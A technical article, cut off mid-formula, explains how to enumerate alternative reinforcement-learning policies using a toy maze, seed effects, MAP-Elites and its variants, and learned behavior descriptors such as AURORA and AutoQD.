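# Enumerating the alternative policies a training setup could produce: quality-diversity search, diversity rewards and saddle-point branching

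## What is being enumerated: policies, seeds and sets of solutions

Reinforcement learning trains a program by scoring its actions and adjusting it toward whatever scored well. The result is a policy, a rule for how to act in each situation. Many tasks have more than one good policy, but a training run produces only one of them, and a second run with the same code and reward may produce another. Enumerating alternative policies means deliberately searching for the ones that a single run misses.

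A list of alternative policies has several uses. A robot with five working gaits can switch when a leg breaks, and a program that must cooperate with strangers does better if it has practiced with partners who play in different ways. *Iteratively Learn Diverse Strategies with State Distance Information* (Fu, Du and colleagues, 2023) names robust robots and human-AI collaboration among the uses. A list can also help diagnose a training setup. Whoever trains a system usually sees the outcome of one run, or a handful, and would like to know which other strategies the same setup might have instilled. Diagnosis is a much more demanding use, because the list must match what the setup really produces, while any working gait can serve as a spare.

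### A maze with two routes

In a three-by-three grid with a wall in the center square, an agent (the program that acts) starts in the middle of the left side, and the exit is in the middle of the right side. One route runs along the top row and the other along the bottom, and each takes four moves.

The state is the square where the agent stands. The possible actions are up, down, left and right, and a move into a wall leaves the agent where it was. The reward is 1 for the move that enters the exit and 0 for every other move. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. Its return is the total reward the agent collects in an episode by following it. Later rewards are usually discounted, so that a reward that arrives after t earlier moves is multiplied by γᵗ, where γ is slightly below 1. With γ = 0.9, both routes have a return of 0.9³ = 0.729, and no policy has a higher return.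 When chance affects the total, a policy's return is the average over episodes.

One more quantity matters throughout. The occupancy measure of a policy records how often the agent visits each state and takes each action there, with later steps discounted. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, write it as

η(s, a) = Σₜ γᵗ · P(agent is in state s at step t and takes action a).

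For the upper route, the entries are 1, 0.9, 0.81 and 0.729 for the four moves in order, and zero everywhere else. The return is the sum of each entry multiplied by the reward for its move. Only the last move has a nonzero reward, which is 1, so the return is 0.729.

A policy that chooses between the two corridors by a coin flip at the start, and then follows the one it enters, has an occupancy measure halfway between those of the two routes. Its return is therefore also 0.729. The same return results from any other probability of going up, so even this toy maze has infinitely many optimal policies.

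### What a seed controls

A seed is the number that fixes a training run's random choices. Nagarajan, Warnell and Stone (2018), in *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, list the usual ones: the initial weights (adjustable numbers) of the neural network, the exploratory actions, the batches of past experience used in each update, and any randomness in the environment. They gave each its own seeded generator, made the arithmetic on the graphics processor repeatable, and obtained identical weights from separate runs. The same program with the same seeds could still give different results on different hardware. Small differences matter because the agent gathers its own data, so a slightly different early experience changes what the agent sees next, and the runs drift apart.

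Suppose the maze agent is trained with a policy gradient method, which makes an action more probable when a high return followed it. At first the agent moves almost at random. Under seed 1 it happens to reach the exit along the top row, so "up" becomes a little more probable at the start. More episodes then pass along the top row, and their updates reinforce the same choice. Under seed 2 the early successes happen to come along the bottom row. The two runs end with opposite strategies that earn the same return.

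The arithmetic behind this is simple. *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (2024) treats a single repeated choice among actions with different payoffs, which is roughly what the agent faces at the start square once it has learned the corridors. Let two actions pay the same reward r, with current probabilities p₁ > p₂. The average update multiplies the ratio p₁/p₂ by

exp(η · (p₁ − p₂) · (r − r̄)),

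where η is now the step size and r̄ is the policy's current average reward. While the agent still wastes some moves on worse actions, r exceeds r̄, the exponent is positive, and the leader pulls further ahead. In the limit it takes everything.

That argument covers the average update, but real training uses noisy samples. A theorem in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) covers the noisy case for REINFORCE, the basic policy gradient method, and GRPO, a variant common in language-model training. With small enough steps, and no penalty tying the policy to a reference policy, both collapse to a deterministic policy with probability 1. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) shows the effect in an experiment with GRPO on a task with three correct answers. Over 300 training steps and five seeds, the total probability of answering correctly stayed high while one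 answer crowded out the other two. The more uneven the starting probabilities, the faster and more predictable the collapse. So the seed determines which strategy wins if the starting probabilities are balanced, but if they heavily favor one strategy, nearly every seed should produce that one, however good the alternative is.

The initial weights don't determine how a training run turns out, at least in simulated robot control. *Is High Variance Unavoidable in RL?*, a 2021 case study, started pairs of runs from the same network and the same first experience but let the rest of the randomness differ. The performance of the paired runs was barely correlated.

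The same thing happens outside toy problems. In *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues (2026) used a standard method three times to train a simulated cheetah to run. One policy starts with a small hop, another walks at first, and the third starts with a medium hop and moves into a larger jump. They propose making the runs agree, and argue that debugging and safety validation otherwise become unreliable. Enumeration starts from the same observation but tries to reveal the variety.

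### Three sets that need not coincide

"The policies a setup could produce" can mean several things, and much confusion comes from sliding between them.

The near-optimal set contains all policies whose return exceeds a chosen fraction of the best possible return. It depends on the task and the fraction, not on training. At 80 percent, the threshold return in the maze is about 0.583.

The reachable set contains the policies that a given training procedure can output across seeds, each with its probability. Hussing and colleagues likewise treat a trained policy as a random draw from the algorithm.

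The found set contains the policies that an enumeration method actually returns.

Suppose that training in the maze uses ordinary sampled policy gradient from a balanced start, and that someone has also run an enumeration method that looks for policies with different average episode lengths. The sets might then overlap as follows.

| Maze policy | Return | Near-optimal | Reachable | Found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
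| Always takes the upper route | 0.729 | yes | yes | yes |
| Always takes the lower route | 0.729 | yes | yes | no |
| Flips a coin at the start | 0.729 | yes | no | no |
| Takes the upper route, but bumps the wall half the time in its middle square | 0.663 | yes | no | yes |
| Walks into the lower left corner and stays there | 0 | no | no | yes |
| Wanders at random | 0.161 | no | yes | no |

The coin-flipper is optimal, but training never ends there because any small preference for one route grows. The lower route is an ordinary outcome of training, but the enumeration missed it because both routes take four moves and the search distinguishes policies only by episode length. The search counted the wall-bumper as a discovery because its episodes are longer, though training to convergence would remove the bumps. A run produces the random wanderer if it stops before the agent first reaches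 the exit.

Running many seeds finds only policies that training can reach, but it can miss rare ones. If one seed in a hundred leads to the lower route, a batch of a hundred runs misses it with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. For a large system, even a hundred full training runs are infeasible.

The "reachable" column depends on the training procedure as well as the maze. In *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, Müller and Cayci (2024) studied the natural policy gradient, a variant that measures the size of a step by how much it changes the action probabilities. In an idealized form, with exact gradients, continuous time and a separate table entry for every state, it converges to the optimal policy closest to the starting policy. If it starts in the maze from a policy that moves uniformly at random, the closest optimal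 policy is the coin-flipper, so it never ends at either pure route. Two training procedures can therefore have reachable sets with no optimal policy in common, even when the maze and the near-optimal set are the same.

### When two policies count as different

No two runs end in exactly the same policy. With one seed, the final policy may have a 99.1 percent chance of moving up at the start, and with another, 99.3 percent. If every such difference counted, the list of policies would be endless, so enumeration needs a rule for which policies to treat as the same.

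Comparing weights is too fine-grained because it treats networks that behave identically as different. The hidden units of a neural network, which sit between input and output, have no meaningful order. As the survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) explains, swapping two units in a layer along with their incoming and outgoing weights leaves the network's function unchanged. A layer of 64 units has 64! orderings, roughly 10⁸⁹, so a single behavior corresponds to a huge number of points in weight space. *System Neural Diversity* (Bettini, Shankar and Prorok, 2023) therefore measures diversity from what policies output.

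Comparing policies only by their behavior in the training environment can miss internal differences that affect behavior elsewhere. Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025), in *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, trained networks with different seeds to imitate the same expert, then formally verified which ones visited the same states and took the same actions. Some of these matching networks relied on different input features, and an ensemble of them could handle a changed environment better than a single network.

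Equal return, by contrast, is too coarse a criterion. It treats the upper and lower routes as the same, though that is the one distinction a person looking at the maze would want to keep.

If two policies count as different whenever they choose different actions in some state, policies that behave identically can be counted as different. The maze has seven squares besides the exit and four actions, so there are 4⁷ = 16,384 deterministic policies. Of these, 128 reach the exit in four moves: 64 by the top and 64 by the bottom. The 64 upper-route policies differ only in the bottom row, where the agent never goes. Yet an upper-route policy and a lower-route policy can agree in six of the seven squares and differ only at the start. Averaging the disagreement over states is worse, because it would rate that pair as nearly identical. Kanervisto, Kinnunen and Hautamäki (2020) demonstrate both problems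 in *General Characterization of Agents by States they Visit*, using unreachable states and "doorways" where one action decides which part of the world the agent sees. Fu and colleagues add an example from simulated football, in which an idle player far from the ball earns the team a high diversity score by acting at random, without changing how the team plays.

Occupancy measures do much better here. They describe a policy only in the states it visits, so the 128 policies reduce to two. They still need a tolerance, or the 99.1 and 99.3 percent policies stay separate. They also ignore how close states are to each other. Fu and colleagues illustrate this with five shortest routes across a five-by-five grid. One route shares no squares with either of two others, so comparing occupancies puts it equally far from both, although only one of the two follows the same edge of the grid. On the same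 grid, one action-based score wrongly rated a pair of similar routes near the diagonal as more different (1/2) than a pair that people would call very different (1/8). Fu and colleagues therefore measure how far apart the visited states are, which gives 5.7 for the similar pair and 11.3 for the dissimilar pair, in line with how the routes look. But distance on a map is also a choice, and a poor one if two neighboring squares lie on either side of a cliff edge.

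The last option is to sort policies by goal. This rule groups the upper and lower routes together if they serve the same goal. It may also separate two policies with identical occupancy measures, for example if one pursues the exit and the other a lamp that happened to hang over the exit during training. Only a distinguishing situation, one in which policies with different goals would act differently, would tell these two apart. Sorting by goal is often the right rule for studying what a training setup has instilled, but it is also the hardest to apply, because a policy's goal can't be observed directly, as visits to a square can.

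Most existing methods distinguish policies only by their behavior. MAP-Elites sorts policies into cells by a behavior descriptor, a short vector summarizing each policy's behavior, and keeps the best policy in each cell. Some later variants learn the descriptor from data. Skill-discovery methods train one network with an extra input that selects among behaviors, and reward it when that input can be inferred from the states it visits. Diversity rewards encourage members of a population to follow trajectories that the others do not. Constrained searches look for policies that differ as much as possible while keeping their return above a fixed fraction of the optimum. Ridge Rider instead searches the training loss. It starts at a saddle point, where the gradient is zero and the loss curves down in some directions and up in others, and follows different downward directions separately.

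## MAP-Elites: keeping the best policy for each kind of behavior

Most search methods keep the best-scoring solution and try small changes to it. This fails when the way to a good solution leads through bad ones. Suppose a robot in a maze earns points for ending close to the exit, and the exit lies just behind a wall. The robot learns to press against the wall, because every route around it first leads away from the exit. Researchers call such a problem deceptive.

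Novelty search, which Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley introduced in 2008, selects candidates for new behavior and ignores their score. The user picks a few numbers that summarize behavior, such as the robot's final position, and a way to measure the distance between two summaries. The search favors candidates whose summaries are far from their nearest neighbors among the candidates seen so far. Once many robots have ended up against the wall, the search stops favoring others that end there, so it spreads through the maze until some robot reaches the exit.

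But novelty search rewards a walking robot for a new way of falling over as readily as for a new gait. In 2011, Lehman and Stanley therefore added competition on performance, but only among candidates that behave alike. According to *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015), they reasoned that making bears and butterflies compete on speed does not help produce the fastest butterfly. MAP-Elites (multi-dimensional archive of phenotypic elites) runs this local competition within each cell of a grid of behaviors.

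### The algorithm, and one insertion

The user chooses a fitness function, usually the policy's return, and a behavior descriptor. Dividing each dimension of the descriptor into intervals produces a grid of cells. The archive stores at most one policy per cell, the best found so far, called that cell's elite.

1. Generate some random policies, evaluate them and place them in their cells.
2. Pick an elite from the archive, with the same chance for each.
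3. Copy it and change the copy's parameters at random (mutation).
4. Run the copy and record its fitness and descriptor.
5. Look up the cell for that descriptor. If the cell is empty, store the copy. If it has an elite, replace the elite only if the copy's fitness is higher, and otherwise discard the copy.
6. Return to step 2 until the budget runs out.

For a simulated two-legged walker, the descriptor could be the percentage of time that each foot touches the ground. Dividing each percentage into fifths gives a 5 by 5 grid, with columns for the left foot and rows for the right. Suppose the algorithm picks the elite in column 3, row 4, which has a fitness of 500, and mutates a copy of it. The copy limps, with its left foot touching the ground 31 percent of the time and its right foot 74 percent, so it belongs in column 2, row 4. Its fitness is 420, so it replaces the elite there, which has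 a fitness of 390.

The copy is worse than its parent, so an ordinary search would discard it. MAP-Elites keeps it because it only had to outperform the other limping policies, and the parent stays in its own cell. The limping policy can now produce offspring too, and one of them may have an excellent gait of a third kind.

Any policy can enter an empty cell, so a shuffle with a fitness of 150 gets in if no other policy has landed there. An archive can therefore contain policies far outside the near-optimal set, because for some kinds of behavior even the best policy the search has found is bad.

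### Scoring an archive

Suppose that before the limper arrived, 9 of the 25 cells had elites. Their fitness values added up to 2,610, and the best was 510. Three measures are common.

Coverage is the share of cells with an elite, here 9/25, or 36 percent. The QD-score is the sum of the fitness values of all elites, here 2,610. Maximum fitness is the fitness of the best elite, here 510. When the limper replaces the old elite, the QD-score rises by 30 to 2,640, while coverage and maximum fitness stay the same. When the shuffler then fills an empty cell, coverage rises to 40 percent and the QD-score to 2,790.

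The QD-score combines the number of filled cells with the fitness of their elites, so six elites with a fitness of 465 each would also add up to 2,790, with a coverage of only 24 percent. Coverage is hard to interpret too, because no one knows how many cells policies could fill. A walker can't keep both feet off the ground for a whole episode, so the corner of the grid where both shares are near zero should stay empty. Mouret and Clune divide by the number of cells that any run of any method in the comparison has filled. Their coverage therefore measures a search relative to the others, and even a score of 100 percent doesn't rule out that all of them missed cells that could be filled.

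Both measures also depend on the grid. If the grid for the same walker uses tenths instead of fifths, it has 100 cells, and neither measure can be compared with its value on the old grid.

### The first experiments

Mouret and Clune tested the algorithm on three problems, in what they called a preliminary draft.

In the first, a small neural network received input from an eight-pixel retina and had to detect whether both halves contained an object. Fitness was the share of correct answers over all 256 possible patterns. The two descriptor dimensions of the 512-by-512 grid were the network's total connection cost and its modularity, meaning how far it splits into separate parts. Over 20 runs per method, MAP-Elites achieved higher coverage, higher average quality and a fitter best network than random sampling, novelty search with local competition, and an ordinary evolutionary algorithm, which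 mutates networks and selects for fitness alone.

The ancestry of the elites suggests why. Most had a parent in the same region of the grid, but over many generations their lineages crossed large parts of it. A network kept only because it was the best of an unusual kind could have a very good descendant elsewhere. Mouret and Clune traced the lineages of four randomly chosen elites and found that all four descended from the same random network. The elites in an archive can therefore share an ancestor, unlike networks from training runs with different seeds, which have separate starting points.

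The second problem was to design soft robots on a 10 by 10 by 10 grid of cubes, each either empty or made of stiff bone, soft tissue or one of two kinds of muscle. Fitness was the distance covered in ten simulated seconds, and the descriptor recorded how much of the robot was bone and how much of the grid it filled. MAP-Elites again had much higher coverage than an ordinary evolutionary algorithm and one with an added reward for diversity. Its best robot was not significantly better than theirs. In the cells that each method filled, MAP-Elites' robots fell further short of the best known for the cell. Mouret and Clune attributed this to the budget, which MAP-Elites had to divide among far more cells. Each method had between five and eight runs because some planned runs had not finished.

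Separate runs found fast robots in the same regions of the grid, but the robots' designs differed from run to run. So the results of MAP-Elites depend on the seed as well. Two runs can fill the same cell with robots that are alike only in their size and how much bone they have.

The third problem used a real arm made of three motors joined by flexible drainpipe. With a few hundred trials, MAP-Elites found how high the arm could reach at each of 64 horizontal positions, including some where random sampling and a regular grid of motor angles did badly. Mouret and Clune considered these data too preliminary for statistics.

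### A robot that learns to limp

The best-known use of an archive comes from the paper where MAP-Elites first appeared, *Robots that can adapt like animals* (2014). Cully, Clune and colleagues wanted a six-legged robot to keep walking after damage that no one had planned for.

The experiment began with a simulation of the intact robot. Each gait had 36 parameters that controlled the rhythm of the joints, and its fitness was the distance walked in five seconds. The descriptor was the share of time that each of the six legs touched the ground, rounded to one of five values, which gives 5⁶ = 15,625 cells. After 40 million simulations, which took about two weeks on a 16-core computer, the archive held roughly 13,000 gaits.

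The team then damaged the real robot. The simulated speeds stored in the archive served as predictions of how fast each gait would now be. The robot tried the most promising gait and measured its actual speed. If a gait that relied on the broken leg failed, the method lowered its predictions for that gait and for others with similar foot contact, so a single trial noticeably changed about 10 percent of the archive. It then picked the next gait, slightly favoring regions where the predictions were still uncertain. The search stopped when a measured speed reached 90 percent of the best remaining prediction.

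Cully and colleagues built eight archives and ran the procedure on the physical robot five times per archive in each of six conditions, for a total of 240 runs. The table compares the median speeds, in meters per second, with those of a standard hand-designed gait.

| Condition | Gait found with the archive | Standard gait |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.24 | 0.04 |
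| One leg without power | 0.22 | 0.03 |
| One leg missing | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| Two legs missing | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| Makeshift repair of one leg | 0.30 | 0.12 |

In the four cases with unrepaired damage, recovery took a median of 66 seconds and eight trials. In simulation, the same trial-and-error method found no working gait when it searched the 36 parameters directly, so its success depended mostly on the archive.

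This is strong evidence that an archive is a good source of backup policies, but little evidence that it helps with diagnosis, since thousands of the other gaits could have been useless or missing without affecting the result.

### Better ways to produce candidates

The basic algorithm mutates blindly. If θ stands for all the parameters of a policy, the offspring is

θ′ = θ + ε, with ε drawn from a normal distribution N(0, σ²I).

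The identity matrix I means every direction in parameter space is equally likely. Several variants keep the archive and change only this step. *Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity* (Bendib, Perrin-Gilbert and Sigaud, 2026) is the source for the two described below.

CMA-ME (2020) replaces I with a matrix C that it adjusts during the search. If mutations that raise two particular parameters together have often led to a new or better elite, CMA-ME adjusts C to make such mutations more common. The name combines MAP-Elites with covariance matrix adaptation, the older optimization method that supplies the adjustment rule.

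PGA-MAP-Elites, from 2021, produces half of the offspring by ordinary mutation and the other half by policy gradient steps. These steps use a critic, a second neural network trained on all the episodes so far to estimate the return that will follow an action in a given state. Each step changes the parent's weights in the direction that raises the critic's estimate. This usually works better than random mutation if the critic is accurate, but the gradient doesn't take the descriptor into account, so it pushes every gait toward higher fitness whether or not the result lands in an unexplored cell. A later variant, DCRL-ME, gives the policy and the critic a target descriptor as an extra input, so that the gradient can move the policy toward a chosen cell.

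Another variant relies on a finding about the parameters of elites. *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation* (2018) examined these parameters instead of the elites' behavior. Elites that behave very differently tend to share the features that make them perform well, so their parameters can be similar. For a simulated arm with two joints, the first, random elites were spread evenly across all combinations of joint angles. After 5,000 generations, they had gathered in one small curved region, though their hands still reached all over the workspace. The paper's term for such a region is the elite hypervolume.

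If elites lie close together, the line between two of them is a promising place to look. The paper's mutation therefore adds a second random term,

θ′ = θ₁ + σ₁ · ε + σ₂ · z · (θ₂ − θ₁),

where ε is random noise in all directions, z is a single random number from a normal distribution, and θ₂ is another elite. On a standard test function with 100 parameters, 10,000 evaluations of this method gave a better maximum than 100,000 evaluations with ordinary mutation. On the six-legged robot the benefit was small, with about 7,270 of 10,000 cells filled instead of 6,720. The robot's elites appeared to form several clusters, and a line between two clusters leads through bad gaits.

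These experiments used joint angles and gait parameters, and the finding doesn't carry over easily to the weights of neural networks. Bendib and colleagues tried generating offspring on the line between two elite networks and saw no consistent improvement. This is probably partly because hidden units can be reordered without changing what a network computes, so averaging two networks whose units are in different orders can destroy what both of them compute.

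### BFM-QD: searching inside a pretrained model

In September 2026, Bendib and colleagues proposed BFM-QD, which runs MAP-Elites without changing the policy network's weights. The network is a behavioral foundation model, pretrained without any reward on a large set of recorded experience. It takes the current state and a latent code z, a vector of 50 numbers in their experiments, and behaves differently for each code. MAP-Elites runs as usual, except that the archive stores codes and mutation changes a code. The search has 50 dimensions instead of the roughly 20,000 of an ordinary small policy network.

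In pretraining, the model learns features φ(s) of each state, and each code z defines a reward φ(s)ᵀz. The policy for z learns to maximize that reward. To do so, the model estimates which states each policy will visit in the future, with later steps discounted, which is much the same information as an occupancy measure. Given a new task, a linear regression of its reward on the features yields a code z* for the task without further training. One variant of BFM-QD uses z* in place of a policy gradient because it takes less compute. It moves a parent 2 percent of the way toward z*, which raises the parent's fitness without making all elites the same.

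The experiments covered 18 tasks with four simulated robots: a walker, a cheetah, a four-legged "ant" in a maze, and an arm that handles a cube. Every archive had 50 by 50 cells, and every run used 200,000 evaluations. On the walker and the cheetah, searching the weights worked nearly as well as searching the latent space. When the walker ran forward, for example, plain MAP-Elites had a QD-score of 15,253, and its latent-space counterpart had 16,471. On two of the four cheetah tasks, PGA-MAP-Elites beat all three main versions of BFM-QD.

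The results were different in the maze, where two tasks rewarded the ant only near a particular far wall. MAP-Elites, CMA-ME, PGA-MAP-Elites and DCRL-ME all scored 0 on both, while CMA-ME in latent space scored 611 and 498. Bendib and colleagues say the weight-space methods also collapsed to near zero on the cube tasks. That is mostly right, but on the task that sorted policies by the angles of the arm's wrist, five of six weight-space methods scored between 152 and 680, against 1,953 for CMA-ME in latent space.

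The advantage comes from pretraining. Bendib and colleagues drew 10,000 codes at random, without any search, and these covered more cells than 10,000 random networks. Random codes for an untrained model of the same design did much worse. The search needed little pretraining. Its results improved sharply within the first 40,000 of 2 million pretraining steps and soon leveled off, although the model kept getting better at solving tasks directly.

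This limits enumeration, because the search can only return behaviors that the frozen model can express, and those depend on the recorded experience. With the same task, grid and budget, pretraining the model on data from an earlier quality-diversity search instead of data from broad exploration lowered the QD-score on the walker from 16,471 to 5,654. An empty cell may therefore mean only that the recorded experience lacked something. Each code also stands for a policy trained on some other reward, so the archive is a collection of policies for other tasks, ranked by how well they do on this one. A later section discusses whether training on the task itself would ever produce them.

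### Where the mechanism breaks

Dividing each of a descriptor's d dimensions into n intervals produces nᵈ cells, so the number of cells grows exponentially as dimensions are added to make the descriptor more detailed. Vassiliades, Chatzilygeroudis and Mouret (2016) measured the effects of this growth in *Using Centroidal Voronoi Tessellations to Scale Up the Multi-dimensional Archive*, using a wheeled robot in a simulated maze. They described the robot's path by an increasing number of positions along it and allowed 200,000 evaluations per run.

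Their remedy was to fix the number of cells in advance. The method scatters many random points over the descriptor space, groups them into, say, 5,000 clusters, and uses the center of each cluster to define a cell. Each policy belongs to the cell whose center is nearest to its descriptor. These are called Voronoi cells, and the rest of MAP-Elites stays the same.

| Descriptor dimensions | Intervals per dimension | Grid cells | Share of grid filled | Share of 5,000 Voronoi cells filled |
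|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 71 | 5,041 | 72% | 73% |
| 10 | 3 | 59,049 | 9% | 46% |
| 20 | 2 | 1,048,576 | 0.5% | 40% |
| 50 | 2 | about 10¹⁵ | too large for memory | 38% |
| 1,000 | – | – | – | 36% |

The shares correspond to about 3,600 elites in two dimensions and about 5,000 in ten and in twenty, so the grid archives did not shrink. But when a grid is almost empty, a new policy rarely has to beat an existing elite, so the archive keeps nearly everything and most parents are mediocre. On the six-legged robot, the best speed fell from 0.47 to 0.16 meters per second when the grid went from 6 to 24 dimensions. With 10,000 Voronoi cells instead of a grid, it fell only to 0.44.

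Voronoi cells restore competition because they are large. Splitting each of 24 dimensions in half creates nearly 17 million grid cells, so 10,000 Voronoi regions must group together many candidates that a grid would separate. Within a fixed budget, making finer distinctions between candidates weakens the competition among them.

Mutation has a different weakness. A random change to thousands of weights usually makes a network slightly worse, and a new behavior often requires many weights to change together. Mutation can still work at that size. Plain MAP-Elites handled the walker's 20,000 or so weights well and beat PGA-MAP-Elites on all four walker tasks, though all the networks discussed here are tiny by current standards. Mutation fails when a behavior needs a long, coordinated sequence of actions before anything visible happens. In the maze, CMA-ME filled only a small cluster of cells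 around the ant's starting point, even when the fitness function merely favored saving energy. With the cube, it found policies that push the cube around the table but almost none that lift it. An untrained network doesn't grasp a cube by accident, and no elite in the archive was close enough to grasping for a mutation to produce it.

The last weakness is part of the design: MAP-Elites keeps one policy per cell, so it discards any variation that the descriptor does not record. How much this matters depends on the use. Cully and colleagues found that the simulated six-legged robot recovered about as well when the descriptor used six measures picked at random from 63 as when it used foot contact. Vassiliades and colleagues tested their maze archives in 16 altered mazes, each with only one open way to the goal. For every altered maze, archives that recorded only the robot's final position still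 contained a controller that came close to the goal. Those controllers sensed the walls, which may have let a single network take several routes.

MAP-Elites can discard a policy that is needed later. Cully and colleagues also built archives for an eight-joint arm that had to drop a ball into a bin, using the position of the hand as the descriptor. Many combinations of joint angles put the hand in the same place, and the archive kept only the one whose angles differed least from each other. The arm reached the bin in every run with 12 of 14 kinds of damage, but in only 60 and 80 percent of runs with the other two, because the damaged arm needed postures that the archive did not contain. Cully and colleagues attribute this mainly to the descriptor, which was too simple to tell such postures apart.

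The same effect explains why a search that sorts policies by episode length misses one of the two routes through the three-by-three maze. Both routes fall in the same cell and earn the same return, and a new policy must beat the elite to replace it, so the search keeps whichever route it finds first and discards the other every time. Mouret and Clune suggest storing several policies per cell, which would help only if something other than the descriptor decided which ones to keep. The user has to choose the descriptor before seeing the policies it should separate, though some later methods try to learn it from data.

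## Behavior descriptors learned from data

A hand-made descriptor can only separate policies in ways its designer thought of. Suppose a robot arm pushes a puck and the descriptor is the puck's final position. The search then looks for many final positions, and a straight push competes with a bank shot that ends in the same spot. Grillotti and Cully (2021) make this objection to hand-made descriptors in *Unsupervised Behaviour Discovery with Quality-Diversity Optimisation*. Their algorithm, AURORA, computes the descriptor from recordings of what the policies did.

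### AURORA: compressing the recordings

AURORA uses an autoencoder, which is a pair of neural networks. The encoder compresses a large input into a few numbers, called the code, which AURORA uses as the descriptor. The decoder rebuilds an approximation of the input from the code. Training reduces the squared difference between the input and the approximation, so the code comes to contain whatever helps most with rebuilding.

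In two of Grillotti and Cully's three simulated tasks, a wheeled robot in a maze and a six-legged robot, the input was a picture of the scene at the end of the episode, or 12,288 numbers. In the third, the puck task, the input was 50 successive positions of the puck, or 100 numbers. The code usually had ten numbers.

1. Search as in MAP-Elites, encoding each new policy's recording to get its descriptor.
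2. After a while, train the autoencoder further on the recordings of all policies in the archive.
3. Recompute the descriptor of every stored policy, because the same recording now has a different code.
4. Return to step 1.

Retraining takes place at iterations 10, 30, 60, 100, 150 and so on. The gaps grow because the archive changes less as the search goes on.

AURORA does not use a grid because the codes have no fixed range. A policy enters the archive if its code is farther than a threshold d from the nearest stored code, or if it outperforms a similar policy. After each iteration, the algorithm multiplies d by 1 + K · (N − N*), where N is the number of stored policies, N* is the desired number and K is a small constant, so d rises when the archive holds too many policies. *Vector Quantized-Elites* (2025) keeps the grid but learns it together with the descriptor.

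Over 20 runs per task, AURORA covered the space of final positions nearly as well as the same search given those positions directly. It also found variety that the hand-made descriptor did not capture. In some runs the six-legged robot learned to roll onto its back, and in the puck task the paths to any one spot were more varied, but average fitness was lower. Two-number codes led to fewer final orientations of the six-legged robot than larger codes did.

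Grillotti and Cully (2022), in *Discovering Unsupervised Behaviours from Full-State Trajectories*, replaced the final picture with the robot's joint angles, position and orientation, measured 30 times per episode. They also argued that spreading out the codes must spread out the behavior. Let s be a trajectory (the full sequence of states in an episode), b its code, and H the entropy, which measures how varied a quantity is. Because the trajectory determines the code,

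H(s) = H(b) + H(s | b).

The variety of trajectories is therefore at least the variety of codes. The last term is the variety among trajectories that share a code. If an archive holds the upper and lower routes through the three-by-three maze, H(s) is one bit. A code that records the route captures the whole bit. If the code records only the final square, it captures none of that variety, and the search gains nothing by keeping both routes.

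LSTM-AURORA encodes whole trajectories with an LSTM, a network that reads a sequence step by step while updating an internal memory. In the version that *AutoQD* (Hedayatian and Nikolaidis, 2025) used for comparison, the LSTM reads every tenth state, a code of four numbers summarizes its final memory, and a decoder rebuilds the sequence from that code. The code can reflect the order of events, but it may also contain almost no information about the trajectory. Kanervisto and colleagues warn that a trajectory decoder can learn to predict each state from the preceding ones without using the code. This warning applies to LSTM-AURORA because its decoder receives the true preceding states during training.

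Methods that learn the descriptor usually score somewhat lower on hand-made measures. *Neuroevolution is a Competitive Alternative to Reinforcement Learning for Skill Discovery* (2022) compared AURORA with MAP-Elites on seven tasks, with five seeds each, and scored both with hand-made descriptors. AURORA's median QD-score was 20 to 36 percent lower on five tasks and higher on the other two.

### AutoQD: descriptors from occupancy measures

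An encoding that reconstructs images or states well may not distinguish policies well. Hedayatian and Nikolaidis instead start from the occupancy measure, because it describes everything a policy does in the states it visits. Their method, AutoQD, maps each policy's occupancy measure to a vector, so that policies with similar measures have nearby vectors, and then compresses the vectors into descriptors.

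The two routes through the three-by-three maze illustrate each step. The center of the maze is at (0, 0), so the top row has height 1 and the bottom row height −1. Actions are also pairs, with (0, 1) for "up" and (1, 0) for "right". Each move combines a position and an action, so it is a vector of four numbers. The occupancies of a route's four moves, scaled to add up to 1, are 0.29, 0.26, 0.24 and 0.21.

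**The distance.** The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures how different two probability distributions are. It uses a kernel, a function that rates the similarity of two vectors. AutoQD uses the Gaussian kernel

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²),

which is 1 for identical vectors and falls toward 0 as they move apart. The width σ determines how quickly it falls. Draw two random moves X and X′ from the upper route and two random moves Y and Y′ from the lower route. Then

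MMD² = E[k(X, X′)] + E[k(Y, Y′)] − 2 · E[k(X, Y)],

where E stands for the average. The MMD is large when moves from the same policy resemble each other more than moves from different policies do. AutoQD sets σ to the square root of the vector's length, which is 2 here, and the MMD between the two routes is then 0.59. The policy that flips a coin at the start is halfway between them, at 0.30 from each. Two policies with the same occupancy measure have an MMD of 0.

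**Random Fourier features.** Computing this distance directly means comparing the moves of every pair of policies, and it gives no policy a position of its own. AutoQD therefore approximates it with D random features of the form

φᵢ(s, a) = √(2/D) · cos(wᵢ · (s, a) + bᵢ),

where wᵢ is a random direction, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1/σ, and bᵢ is a random offset between 0 and 2π.

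Suppose one random direction depends only on height. Ignoring the constant factor, the feature with an offset of 3π/2 is the sine of the height, which is 0.84 in the top row, −0.84 in the bottom row and 0 at the start. With an offset of 0, the feature is the cosine, which is 0.54 in both rows and so doesn't distinguish the routes. AutoQD uses 100 features because a single one can easily miss a difference.

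**The policy embedding.** The vector for a policy is the average of its features over the moves it makes,

ψ = (1 − γ) · Σₜ γᵗ · φ(sₜ, aₜ),

averaged again over several episodes. The factor 1 − γ makes the weights add up to 1 in an endless episode. In the maze, where the scaled occupancies do the same job, the sine feature averages 0.60 for the upper route and −0.60 for the lower one. The distance between two embeddings combines such differences over all features.

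**The theorem.** Hedayatian and Nikolaidis state that this distance approximates the MMD. Let each embedding be an average over n independent samples from the occupancy measure, and let d be the length of a state-action vector. The probability that the distance is off by ¾ε or more is then at most

2e^(−cnε²) + O(ε⁻² · e^(−Dε²/(64(d + 2)))) + 6e^(−nε²/8),

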